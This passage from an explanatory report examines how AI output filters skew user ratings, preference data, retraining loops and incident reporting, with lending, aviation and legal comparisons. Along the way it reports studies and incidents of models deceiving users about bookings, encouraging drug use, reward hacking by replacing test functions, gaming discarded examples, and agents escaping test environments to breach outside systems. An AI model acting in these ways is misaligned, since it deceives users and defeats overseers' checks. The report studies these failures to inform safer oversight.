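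The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge which revision was better. The judge chose the fixed one in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. It could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than chance. The labels for which revisions fixed the problem may also be unreliable, because they came from another AI grader that agreed only weakly with human checkers on real conversations. But the judge also struggled in a cleaner test with planted errors, where it chose the fixed answer in 55% of the large model's cases. A judge model may therefore miss some faults that users would have noticed in a blocked answer.

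### Comparisons that never happen

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes how ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same request and asks which is better. If the filter blocks either answer, there is no comparison to record.

A pair is lost if the filter stops either answer, so pairs disappear faster than single answers. Suppose a filter stops half of all detailed answers on a subject and a tenth of the vague ones, each independently. Then 81% of pairs with two vague answers survive, compared with 45% of mixed pairs and 25% of pairs with two detailed answers. The reward model gets plenty of evidence about which vague answer is better, but little about what separates a good detailed answer from a bad one.

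If the filter always stops a certain kind of answer, the reward model gets no comparisons with it at all. Many reward models give each answer a score and turn the difference between two scores, d, into the probability that people prefer the higher one:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If one answer scores 1.1 higher than another, for example, the predicted probability that users prefer it is 75%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices. A blocked answer that appears in no pair could have any score without making the match worse. In practice, the reward model will score it by its resemblance to answers that users did compare. The model might score it highly because it has learned that users prefer more detail, or poorly because it has learned that they prefer a cautious tone, and the comparison data can't show which score is right.

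If developers keep the blocked answers, they can pay annotators to compare them. This fills the gap in preference data for subjects the annotators understand. But Cai and Li point out that users ask about topics that hired annotators may not know, and that users are better judges of answers to their own questions. Few annotators could tell a good answer from a merely plausible one in the subjects that filters block most, such as virology.

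A fallback can corrupt comparisons as well as remove them. Many users choose carelessly, so Cai and Li propose showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model and checking how often the user picks the stronger one. In their formula, that chance is 50% plus the user's attentiveness (from 0 to 1) times the stronger model's lead over 50%. If careful people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, its lead is 20 percentage points, so a fully attentive user will pick it 70% of the time and a completely inattentive one 50%.

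Suppose a biologist compares answers this way, but the filter replaces the stronger model's answer with one from the weaker model in 80% of pairs. Both answers in those pairs then come from the weaker model, so even a careful reader has no reason to favour either. The biologist will choose the answer labelled as the stronger model's 54% of the time, and the formula will give an attentiveness of 0.2. A developer that kept only attentive users' choices would probably discard this expert's data. Cai and Li assume that the stronger model's lead is the same for all users and suggest grouping users by topic when it is not. Grouping would help here only if the developer also knew which answers the filter had replaced.

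### Ratings of the wrong model

Suppose that a developer collects 10,000 ratings for a model whose filter hands some requests to a weaker fallback. The numbers are invented.

| Who wrote the rated answer | Ratings | Thumbs-up | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested model | 9,500 | 7,600 | 80% |
| Fallback | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All ratings, filed under the requested model | 10,000 | 7,900 | 79% |

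Overall approval is off by only one point, so nobody looking at that figure would suspect a problem. But if the filter diverts every biology request and nothing else, all 500 biology ratings describe the fallback, and the developer has none for its best model. The developer would conclude that its best model has 60% approval in biology, 20 points below its other subjects, and might spend months trying to improve it. If users had rated that model's own biology answers, its approval in biology could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, and its overall approval anywhere from 76% to 81%.

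A 5% share is realistic for such a mix-up. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that outside testers at Artificial Analysis saw Claude Fable 5 fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in their index, mostly science questions.

Anthropic's API identifies the model that answered, but a developer can still attribute a rating to the wrong model. When a filter stops a streaming answer partway, the stream's opening record has already listed the requested model, and Anthropic tells developers to read the answering model from later records. Software that saves only the opening record will attribute the whole answer to the requested model, Fable 5. If the filter acts before the first word, the opening record lists the fallback model, so the same software will label some fallback answers correctly and others incorrectly.

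Even when ratings are filed correctly, users may be rating the filter rather than the answer. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic (2026) told users of its apps to click thumbs-down on the fallback answer if they thought the filter had flagged their request by mistake. A thumbs-down could therefore mean a bad answer or a mistaken flag, and the developer can't tell which without a written comment. If 100 of the 200 thumbs-down on the fallback in the example were complaints about the switch, then 300 of the 400 people who rated the answer itself liked it, and the fallback's approval was 75%, not 60%.

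Refusal notices cause the same confusion even when no fallback is used. If 300 users give a refusal notice a thumbs-down and the log counts those as ratings of the requested model, the model's approval rate drops from 80% to 77.6%. An analyst might conclude that the model refuses too often, even though the filter stopped those requests and the model might have answered them.

Users can allow for a switch when they know about it, but one of Fable 5's filters at first gave them no notice. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that, according to Anthropic's system card, the model would identify requests about frontier AI development and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. The company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and so produce very few false positives. After an outcry, it apologised and made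 the fallback visible. Anyone who gave one of those weakened answers a thumbs-down had no way of knowing that they weren't rating Fable 5's normal work.

### Users who rephrase, stop asking or leave

A filter also changes what people ask next. Anthropic tells users who switch back to Fable after a fallback that editing their previous message often helps, because the original request can trigger the filter again. *Handling stop reasons*, Anthropic's developer guide from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests rephrasing a refused request (in its sample code) and moving to an older model if refusals are frequent.

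These reactions affect the logs differently. A user who rephrases adds a second request for the same question, often a vaguer one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used software to find feedback in conversations, and counted "repeat or rephrase" as a category of negative feedback. A developer using the same approach could count a rewording after a block as dissatisfaction with the model's answer, even though the user received no answer. Users who move to an older model add to that model's log, while those who leave stop producing data.

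In another invented example, 900 ordinary users and 100 biologists each ask ten questions a week, and all of the biologists' questions are about biology. Biology makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, or 10%. The developer then introduces a strict filter. Forty biologists leave, 30 stay but ask only about other subjects, and 30 rephrase every question once. The log now contains 600 biology requests out of 9,900, or 6%, but only 300 different biology questions. The biologists still want to ask 1,000 biology questions a week, but the developer could easily conclude that interest in biology has fallen. If all 100 had stayed and rephrased every question once, the share would have risen to 18%, even though interest had not changed.

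The users who stay may also differ from those who left. A biologist with a cheap alternative leaves early, while one whose employer pays for the product may put up with many blocks. Later ratings in biology will come disproportionately from users who tolerate blocks or whose questions rarely trigger the filter.

Anthropic says that it does not currently recommend its Fable models for professional biology research and drug development, so some of the people best qualified to rate the models' biology answers will have gone elsewhere before sending a request. Billing may also affect who stays. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for biology requests that a filter blocks before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. Retrying a blocked request therefore costs a biologist more than a security engineer, so the two groups could give up at different rates even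 if the filters blocked them equally often.

Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. These users produce no automatic fallback answers to rate, and they probably produce more edited requests. A developer who compared their ratings with other users' ratings would be comparing self-selected groups, since some people may have turned switching off because the filter had already annoyed them.

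It is much less clear how common these reactions are than how they would distort the data. Anthropic's help pages explain what users can do after a block but do not give figures for how many edit, switch back or give up. One user who replied to the company's June announcement complained of having to stop the fallback's answer, select Fable again and retry, so the behaviour does occur, but one complaint cannot show how often. The experiments on ratings, copying and comparisons did not follow real users after a block either, so they cannot show whether a filter makes a blocked subject look more or less popular in the logs.

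## What happens when models and filters are retrained on filtered data?

Developers use deployment data to train the next version of a model and often of its filter. The current filter determines which responses users see and react to, and those reactions become training data. The retrained model and filter then shape the next batch of data, so an error in one round can carry over into later ones, where it may shrink, persist or grow.

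Researchers have studied similar loops in lending. A refused loan can hurt an applicant's finances, which makes the next model more likely to refuse the same person. The usual response is to keep retraining on the newest data. Under certain conditions, this leads to a stable model, which already fits the population its decisions produce, so further retraining leaves it unchanged. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, asked what happens to this retraining when the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepted.

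### A lender that learns only from accepted applicants

They prove in Proposition 3.1 that one round of retraining on accepted cases can give a model as far from the right one as the range of allowed models permits. In the proof's example, recast here as lending, 90% of applicants have a feature x = −1, the other 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, θ, which can be anywhere from 0 to a maximum B. It estimates the probability of repayment as 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone for whom θx is at least 0.

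Training picks the θ with the lowest average loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the outcomes. With data on all applicants, the average is

loss = 0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

Raising θ improves the predictions for the 10% and worsens them for the 90%, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0. The lender then accepts everyone.

But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it refuses everyone with x = −1, so only the second term of the formula is left in its data. That term keeps falling as θ rises, so training picks B. The next round's data has the same gap, so training picks B again. The table shows the result for B = 3.

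| | θ = 0 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of repayment, x = 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Predicted chance of repayment, x = −1 | 50% | 5% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 100% | 10% |
| Loss for applicants with x = 1 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Loss for all applicants | 0.69 | 2.75 |

A lender that tested the new model only on accepted applicants would find a loss of 0.05 and conclude that retraining had worked very well.

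A filter could go wrong in the same way. Let x = −1 stand for answers in technical language and x = 1 for answers in plain language, and suppose all of them are harmless. A filter with a slight initial bias against technical language blocks 90% of the answers. If the developer retrains it only on delivered answers, the bias becomes as strong as the model allows.

Nobody in the example changes their behaviour because of the model, so the missing outcomes cause the whole error. But the example is artificial because the model has only one adjustable number. It cannot learn that everybody repays, and raising its prediction for one group lowers its prediction for the other. The proposition shows how large the error can get but does not estimate its typical size.

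### Planning for the worst case

The lender still knows the features of the people it refused. Valdrighi and colleagues use these to set a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. With no knowledge at all, the limits are 0 and 1. Training uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and the following formula for refused ones:

worst-case loss = L₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

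L₀ is the loss if the applicant would default, and Δ is the extra loss if the applicant would repay instead. If the true chance of repayment is α, the expected loss is L₀ + αΔ. This is a straight line in α, so it is highest at one of the two limits on α. The logarithm replaces choosing the higher of the two values with a smooth formula, which is easier to use in training and overstates the worst case by at most 0.69.

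In the example above, this formula with limits of 0 and 1 gives θ = 0.11 instead of 3. That is much closer to the right answer, but the lender still refuses the 90% of applicants whose predicted chance of repaying, 47%, is below the 50% threshold. If the lender knew that at least 80% of the refused applicants would repay, retraining would bring θ back to 0 and the lender would accept everyone.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that models trained this way stay within a bounded distance of the stable model that complete data would have produced. For a simple model such as logistic regression, the error added in one round is at most a constant times the average of u − l, counting accepted applicants as zero. A lender that refuses 30% of applicants and knows their chances to within 0.1 would have an average of 0.03. The guarantee needs three things:

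- The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point.
- A small change in the model must cause only a small change in the population.
- Every refused applicant's true chance of repaying must lie between the limits.

Even then, the proof doesn't show that retraining ever settles down, only that it stays near the right model.

The method narrows the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. A constant sets the most the chance can change per unit of distance between two applicants' profiles. If the constant is 0.15 and applicants with a certain profile repay 60% of the time, a refused applicant one unit away from that profile has a chance between 45% and 75%. Data from accepted applicants cannot show whether the constant also holds below the threshold.

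The researchers tested the method in a simulated lending market based on real credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, the lender saw 100,000 applicants and accepted those whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 50%. Credit scores then rose for people who were likely to repay and fell for the rest. Training penalized the model for scoring Black and white applicants differently.

The gap between the limits for refused applicants soon narrowed to about 0.1, and by the end the limits averaged 0.16 and 0.24. Of the methods without access to the missing outcomes, this method came closest to the performance of the model trained on complete data, nearly matching it. Reusing data from earlier rounds gave almost the same result as training on accepted applicants alone, so adding older data did not fix the problem.

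In the main tests, the researchers gave the method the correct constant. When the constant was off by up to 50% in either direction, the loss stayed at 0.336, but the distance from the stable model ranged from 0.159 to 0.282. In another test, they estimated the constant from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

### From lending to language models

Many output filters also use a fixed threshold, so retraining on more data from the same side of the threshold can make an error worse for them too. The guarantee is harder to apply here because the lending model used only a credit score, a group and a constant, while a language model has billions of parameters and its loss has no single lowest point. A filter that applies a simple classifier to the internal activations of an unchanging model would come closer to meeting the guarantee's conditions.

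Similar texts can also differ greatly in risk. Two applicants with nearly the same credit score probably carry nearly the same risk, but changing one digit in a dose can make harmless medical advice dangerous. Any constant large enough to allow for such changes might leave the limits at 0 and 1.

If people don't review blocked responses, the direction of the errors depends on whether the developer retrains the filter or the main model. In lending, a single model makes the decisions and learns from them, whereas in an AI product the filter makes the decisions and both the filter and the main model may learn from the results. The table assumes that people don't review blocked responses and that the developer labels these responses with the filter's own verdict when retraining the filter.

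| Response | Effect of retraining the main model | Effect of retraining the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | None if the developer discards it; discourages the response if the block counts as a failure | Repeats a correct verdict |
| Harmless, blocked | None if the developer discards it; discourages a good response if the block counts as a failure | Repeats a mistake |
| Harmful, delivered | Encourages the response if users liked it; discourages it if they complained | Corrects the mistake if somebody reports it |
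| Harmless, delivered | Follows the user's reaction | Repeats a correct verdict |

The main model may never learn that a blocked response was bad, and the filter may never learn that a block was wrong. Counting every blocked response as a failure solves the first problem, but the main model then also learns to avoid good answers that the filter blocked by mistake.

### Retraining the model on what passes

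In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of discarding bad responses that is now mostly of historical interest. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The four settings were therapy-style conversations, ticket booking, advice about risky choices and political questions. In each round, they used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

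Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved normally with the others.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before they reached training. They tried four designs:

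- A general instruction to identify harmful behaviour.
- An instruction based on a set of written principles.
- A harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2.
- The general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations used as negative examples instead of discarded.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no veto design worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, they stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user would eventually discover.

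Williams and colleagues found different causes in different settings. In booking and advice, the veto model missed the subtler steering, even though it was told in the booking setting that users could not see the error messages. In therapy and politics, the veto model removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the main model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it let through.

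These vetoes came after the simulated users had reacted, whereas an output filter acts before a real user can react. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when developers discard data, but not how real users respond to a block. A similar experiment, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), found that a small Qwen model's honesty dropped substantially only when nearly 40% of users gave biased feedback. The two results are compatible because the 2% figure is about selective behaviour towards a few users.

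Later work shows that discarding can be effective when the check is accurate. In *Steering RL Training*, another small Qwen model solved programming problems and could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. With no intervention, it cheated 79% of the time. When the researchers discarded the samples that a perfect monitor flagged as cheating, the rate fell to 0.9%. When they penalised those samples instead, it was about 0%. Discarding did not fully prevent cheating because the model sometimes tried to replace the test function and also gave a correct answer. Those samples did not count as cheating, so they stayed in training and the model tried to replace the function more often.

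Habits can also spread through samples that contain no bad outcomes. Azarbal and others reported in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that training on perfectly labelled outcomes could still make a model more inclined to cheat. Half of the reasoning texts in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. A filter that checks only final answers would leave such reasoning in the data.

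The clearest example from a real product comes from the coding tool Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Composer sends commands to other software, such as a request to read a file. At first, the developers discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer then learned to send invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for discarded examples.

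A calculation with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point and the model fails 80% of the time on a certain kind of task. A real attempt averages −0.6, while a broken command that the developer discards scores 0, so training favours the broken command. If a broken command also loses a point, the real attempt scores higher on average. Cursor made that change, and Jackson and colleagues say it fixed the problem.

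Discarding blocked responses could have the same effect in a subject where users dislike most of the answers they receive. Retraining would make the model less likely to give the answers that users rated, and so relatively more likely to give those that the filter blocked. The incentive is the same, but it is unknown whether this has happened with a safety filter.

User feedback can also weaken other safeguards in training. After a ChatGPT update in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

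### Retraining the filter on its own verdicts

A filter's logs contain its verdicts but no evidence of which ones were wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this problem in training where an automatic checker marks a model's answers. It assumes an unusually complete record of every prompt, answer and mark, and even the model's internal calculations. If the checker is the only source of feedback on correctness, this record doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones the checker accepted, because different sets of truly correct answers would have produced the same record.

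A developer that trains a new filter on the old one's decisions is in the same position. Suppose the old filter blocked 600 harmless questions about server security. Those questions are all labeled harmful in the new training data, so a new filter that agrees with every label would look perfect while repeating all 600 mistakes.

Harmful responses that a filter misses are easier to find than harmless ones it blocks, because they reach users and can lead to complaints or news stories. If developers retrain mainly after such reports, their filters will tend to become stricter over time. For example, Anthropic's new filter after the Amazon report flagged more harmless coding requests.

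The filter's errors can also spread to the main model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a model that repeatedly generates data, discards whatever an outside verifier rejects and retrains on the rest. In their mathematical setting, the model can improve at first because the verifier removes noise, but in the long run its estimate moves to the centre of the range the verifier accepts. If the correct value is 10 and that range is centred on 12, the model's estimate ends up at 12. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not the final estimate.

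Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining with a verifier, it produced clear digits, but without one its output deteriorated badly. Filtering can therefore work much better than retraining on everything if the verifier is good. Unlike their verifier, a safety filter rejects only text that looks harmful, and language models also train on a lot of data that never went through the filter. The filter should therefore affect these models less, and mostly on the subjects it blocks.

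### When one tool filters, labels and grades

Testing the new model should reveal inherited errors, unless the test depends on the same filter. This happened with Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is. The tool is due to close on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to filter training text in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61.

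Perspective was biased toward flagging African-American English and text by or about LGBTQ people, and an early version scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Developers who removed flagged text from training data therefore removed a disproportionate share of these groups' writing. Researchers also used Perspective's scores both to train other toxicity classifiers and to evaluate them, so a classifier that reproduced Perspective's mistakes scored better than one that avoided them.

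Suppose that two language models each write 1,000 answers, 20 of which are abusive, and that the same tool filters training text and measures toxicity. The first model was trained on unfiltered text, and 200 of its harmless answers are in a dialect that the tool often mistakes for abuse. The tool flags all the abusive answers and half of the dialect ones, which gives this model a toxicity rate of 12%. The second model was trained on filtered text and never uses the dialect, so its rate is 2%. Filtering appears to have removed five-sixths of the toxicity, but it has only removed the dialect, and both models are equally abusive.

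Recommendation systems have a similar problem because people react only to the items they are shown. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), adding those reactions to the training data makes under-representation worse, and adding them to the test data makes the evaluation more biased.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's errors grew as they passed through this loop, but acknowledge that they did not measure the growth. Their evidence for the individual parts of the loop is stronger. For example, they cite an earlier study that rescored a well-known set of prompts after Jigsaw updated the tool without announcing it. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A developer comparing an old model's score with a new one's could have mistaken the effect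 of the update for an improvement in the model.

### When the loop corrects itself

Some loops stay under control because enough new information comes in from outside. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, considered a dataset that grows each round by m examples with human labels and k examples labelled by the current model. If each newly trained model exaggerates a bias in its training data by at most δ, the total bias never grows by more than

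(m + k) / m × δ

The limit is 2δ when half of the new labels come from people and 5δ when a fifth do, and there is no limit when none do.

The limit is useful only when δ is small. In one of their experiments, a model labelled people by gender in photographs of activities where about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% as women, so δ was 20 percentage points. Even when people supplied half of the new labels, the formula's limit was 110%, which is higher than any possible share. After 16 rounds the share had reached 95%, or 97% when people supplied only a fifth of the labels. In an easier task with a small δ, recognising dogs among other images, the bias grew by less than one percentage point.

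Human labels give a filter this protection only if they include blocked responses. Taori and Hashimoto assume that the human examples come from the whole original population, so even a million human judgements of delivered responses alone would not be enough.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system with this kind of outside check. Twenty senior moderators labelled its first cases, and the team accepted a batch only when agreement in a blind second review exceeded 95%. Once the system is running, it stores new cases separately, and moderators check a sample of its labels against their own judgement. When choosing the system's thresholds, the team penalises settings both for flagging safe posts and for missing harmful ones.

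Without such a check, it matters most whether the filter is too loose or too strict. If it is too loose, harmful responses reach users, some of them complain, and developers can improve the next version. If it is too strict, the responses that would reveal the error never reach anyone. The two-group lending example has the same asymmetry. At θ = 0, the lender accepts everyone and keeps getting complete data, but from any higher value, θ goes to the maximum and stays there. To get out, the lender needs evidence about the people it refuses. For a filter, comparable evidence could come from user appeals, human review of blocked text, or the release of a small random share of low-risk blocked responses.

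## Which failures go missing from incident reports?

Incident reports, the written accounts of failures that companies and regulators collect, mostly leave out harmful responses that a filter blocked. A report on an AI product usually requires that a response reach a person, that somebody recognise it as harmful, and that a channel accept the report, and a filter removes cases at the first step. User complaints have the same limit, so they can show a developer that its filter is too loose only after a harmful response has reached somebody.

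OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the ways the company may detect a safety incident: automated monitoring, employee concerns, user feedback, notice from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff then judge whether the event counts as an incident and how severe it is, and check whether any law requires a report. Users, regulators and journalists rarely know what a blocked response contained, so a report about that response would have to start with the company's own monitoring or staff.

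Some of that monitoring also depends on users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond in real conversations, because laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything that happens after release. This method cannot find misbehaviour in a response that no user saw.

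A filter also changes which failures people report. In an invented example, a filter blocks 95% of hacking instructions but does not check drug doses. Users report 10% of the wrong doses they receive but only 2% of the hacking instructions that get past the filter, because most people who receive those instructions asked for them.

| Stage | Hacking instructions | Wrong drug doses | Hacking as a share of the total |
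|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| The filter delivers | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Users report | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The model writes ten times as many hacking instructions as wrong doses, but a developer could hardly tell this from a single report. A developer that ranked the model's faults by number of reports would put wrong doses first, which may be a sensible order for fixing what still reaches users.

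### Why aviation collects near misses

In a near miss, something stops a failure before it causes harm. A harmful response that a filter blocks is a near miss, and so is a plane that clears a mountain by a few metres.

*Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes how the United States came to collect such cases. A crew from one airline narrowly missed a mountain. The airline quickly warned its own crews but not other airlines, and a plane from another airline later crashed. During the crash investigation, the industry and the government agreed that the country needed a reporting system for near misses.

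NASA has run that system since 1976. The system has collected over 2 million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, offers limited immunity to people who report.

Near misses matter most where accidents are rare. Jens Rasmussen pointed out in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that designers of large industrial plants cannot learn from accidents the way road safety engineers do, because even one accident would be unacceptable. They have to estimate risk from incidents, near misses and single faults instead.

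Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain, but a chatbot user who sees a refusal notice cannot tell whether the filter stopped dangerous instructions or a harmless answer. Although some interfaces give more detail than others, the developer is often the only party that could report the near miss.

### How layered defences hide failures

Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, also explained why near misses can build up unnoticed in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He argued that hazardous plants have several defences, so one fault does not cause an accident, and breaking one defence "has no immediate, visible effect". Meanwhile, managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. They can see the money and effort saved but not the shrinking safety margin, so the defences tend to decay until an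 ordinary mistake causes an accident.

One of his examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different people had added equipment, let trucks carry excess loads, taken too many passengers and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see how the risks added up.

In *Critical Issues*, Rasmussen compared such plants with driving through Paris at rush hour, where drivers survive because they see the effects of a slip at once and can correct it. He also warned that a successful safety programme is an early target for cuts because it has no visible results.

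Much of this applies to AI companies. Incident counts stay low whether the model becomes safer or the filter catches more, so the team that trains the model cannot tell from the count which happened. The team sees costs, speed and user ratings directly, and it could cut back on safety training without causing a rise in incidents. A filter that annoys many users is also easy to argue against when there are few incidents to justify it.

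The comparison is weaker in one respect, because many of Rasmussen's faults are silent. A mechanic who leaves a backup valve shut may not find out until somebody needs the valve. A filter can log each thing it blocks. When it does, the evidence stays hidden only if nobody passes it to the people who train the model. AI systems can have silent faults too, such as a classifier that no longer recognises a rare and dangerous kind of request.

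Rasmussen's evidence for his theory is also selective, because he drew on investigations of disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl. These leave out systems whose defences held, or decayed without an accident, so they can show how layered defences fail but not how often. His practical advice does not depend on knowing how often they fail. He wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," so he wanted decision-makers to see how close they were to the limits of safe operation.

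### When failures double and incidents do not

Suppose a developer updates its model and filter together. The numbers are invented, and the "before" column is World A from the earlier example.

| Per million responses | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful responses written | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Filter's catch rate | 90% | 95% |
| Harmful responses stopped | 18,000 | 38,000 |
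| **Harmful responses delivered** | **2,000** | **2,000** |
| Harmless responses stopped (1%) | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| **Total blocked** | **27,800** | **47,600** |

Suppose an updated model produces harmful responses twice as often as the old one, but the output filter blocks enough of them that users still receive 2,000 per million responses. If users report one in every hundred harmful responses they receive, the developer gets 20 reports per million responses both before and after the update.

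While the filter works, users are no worse off than before the update. Without it, 40,000 harmful responses per million would reach them, up from 20,000 before the update. This matters if the filter breaks down, if somebody gets past it, or if the developer offers the same model elsewhere with different filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each percentage point lost from the filter's catch rate would also let through another 400 harmful responses per million, compared with 200 before.

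The number of blocks rose by 71%, so anyone watching it would have noticed a change, but they could not have identified the cause from that number alone. The total would have been almost the same, at 47,400, if the true failure rate had stayed at 2% and the catch rate at 90%, but the filter had started blocking 3% of harmless responses instead of 1%. As with Worlds A and C, developers could distinguish the two cases by reviewing a sample of the blocked responses. About 80% would be harmful if the model had got worse, compared with 38% if the filter had started blocking more harmless responses.

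The number of blocks also changes when users ask riskier questions or developers move a threshold. A rise is a reason to investigate, but a steady number doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

### What the law requires developers to report

The main European and Californian rules mostly require reports of harm that has already happened.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

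- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets out the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that does not include every chatbot. In draft guidance, the European Commission gave August 2026 as the start date. That guidance predates *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

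A harmful response that never reaches anyone does not normally lead to any of these harms, so it falls outside the definition. But if a filter wrongly blocked a correct answer about treating an overdose and the user died, the block might count as a serious incident, because the definition includes incidents that lead to harm "indirectly".

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and the code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the reporting deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of the event. An ordinary blocked answer does not fall into either category.

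California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of the most computationally expensive models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
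- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

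Only the deception category could plausibly include a blocked output. Suppose an AI agent tries to send its monitor a false record of its actions, and a filter stops the message. Nobody is hurt, but the developer might have to report the attempt if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A blocked answer about making a poison would not qualify, however dangerous the text, because the model was not deceiving its developer.

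Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must produce an anonymised summary every year. According to the State of California, the first summary is due on 1 January 2027.

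### What public lists of incidents include

The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news articles. Unlike the laws, it also covers cases without harm, which it calls hazards. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies a public warning about future models as a hazard. A dangerous response that a filter blocked might also fit the definition, but it could enter the monitor only if a journalist reported on it.

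Events that affect other companies are more likely to attract that coverage. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) records how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July 2026 and broke into systems at companies including Modal and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Lists built from companies' own documents depend heavily on which companies publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have described more cases in enough detail to be included, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The paper also reports that one set of model answers contained over 100 cheating solutions, and that there were probably more attempts that failed. Outputs blocked by a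 filter are similar failed attempts.

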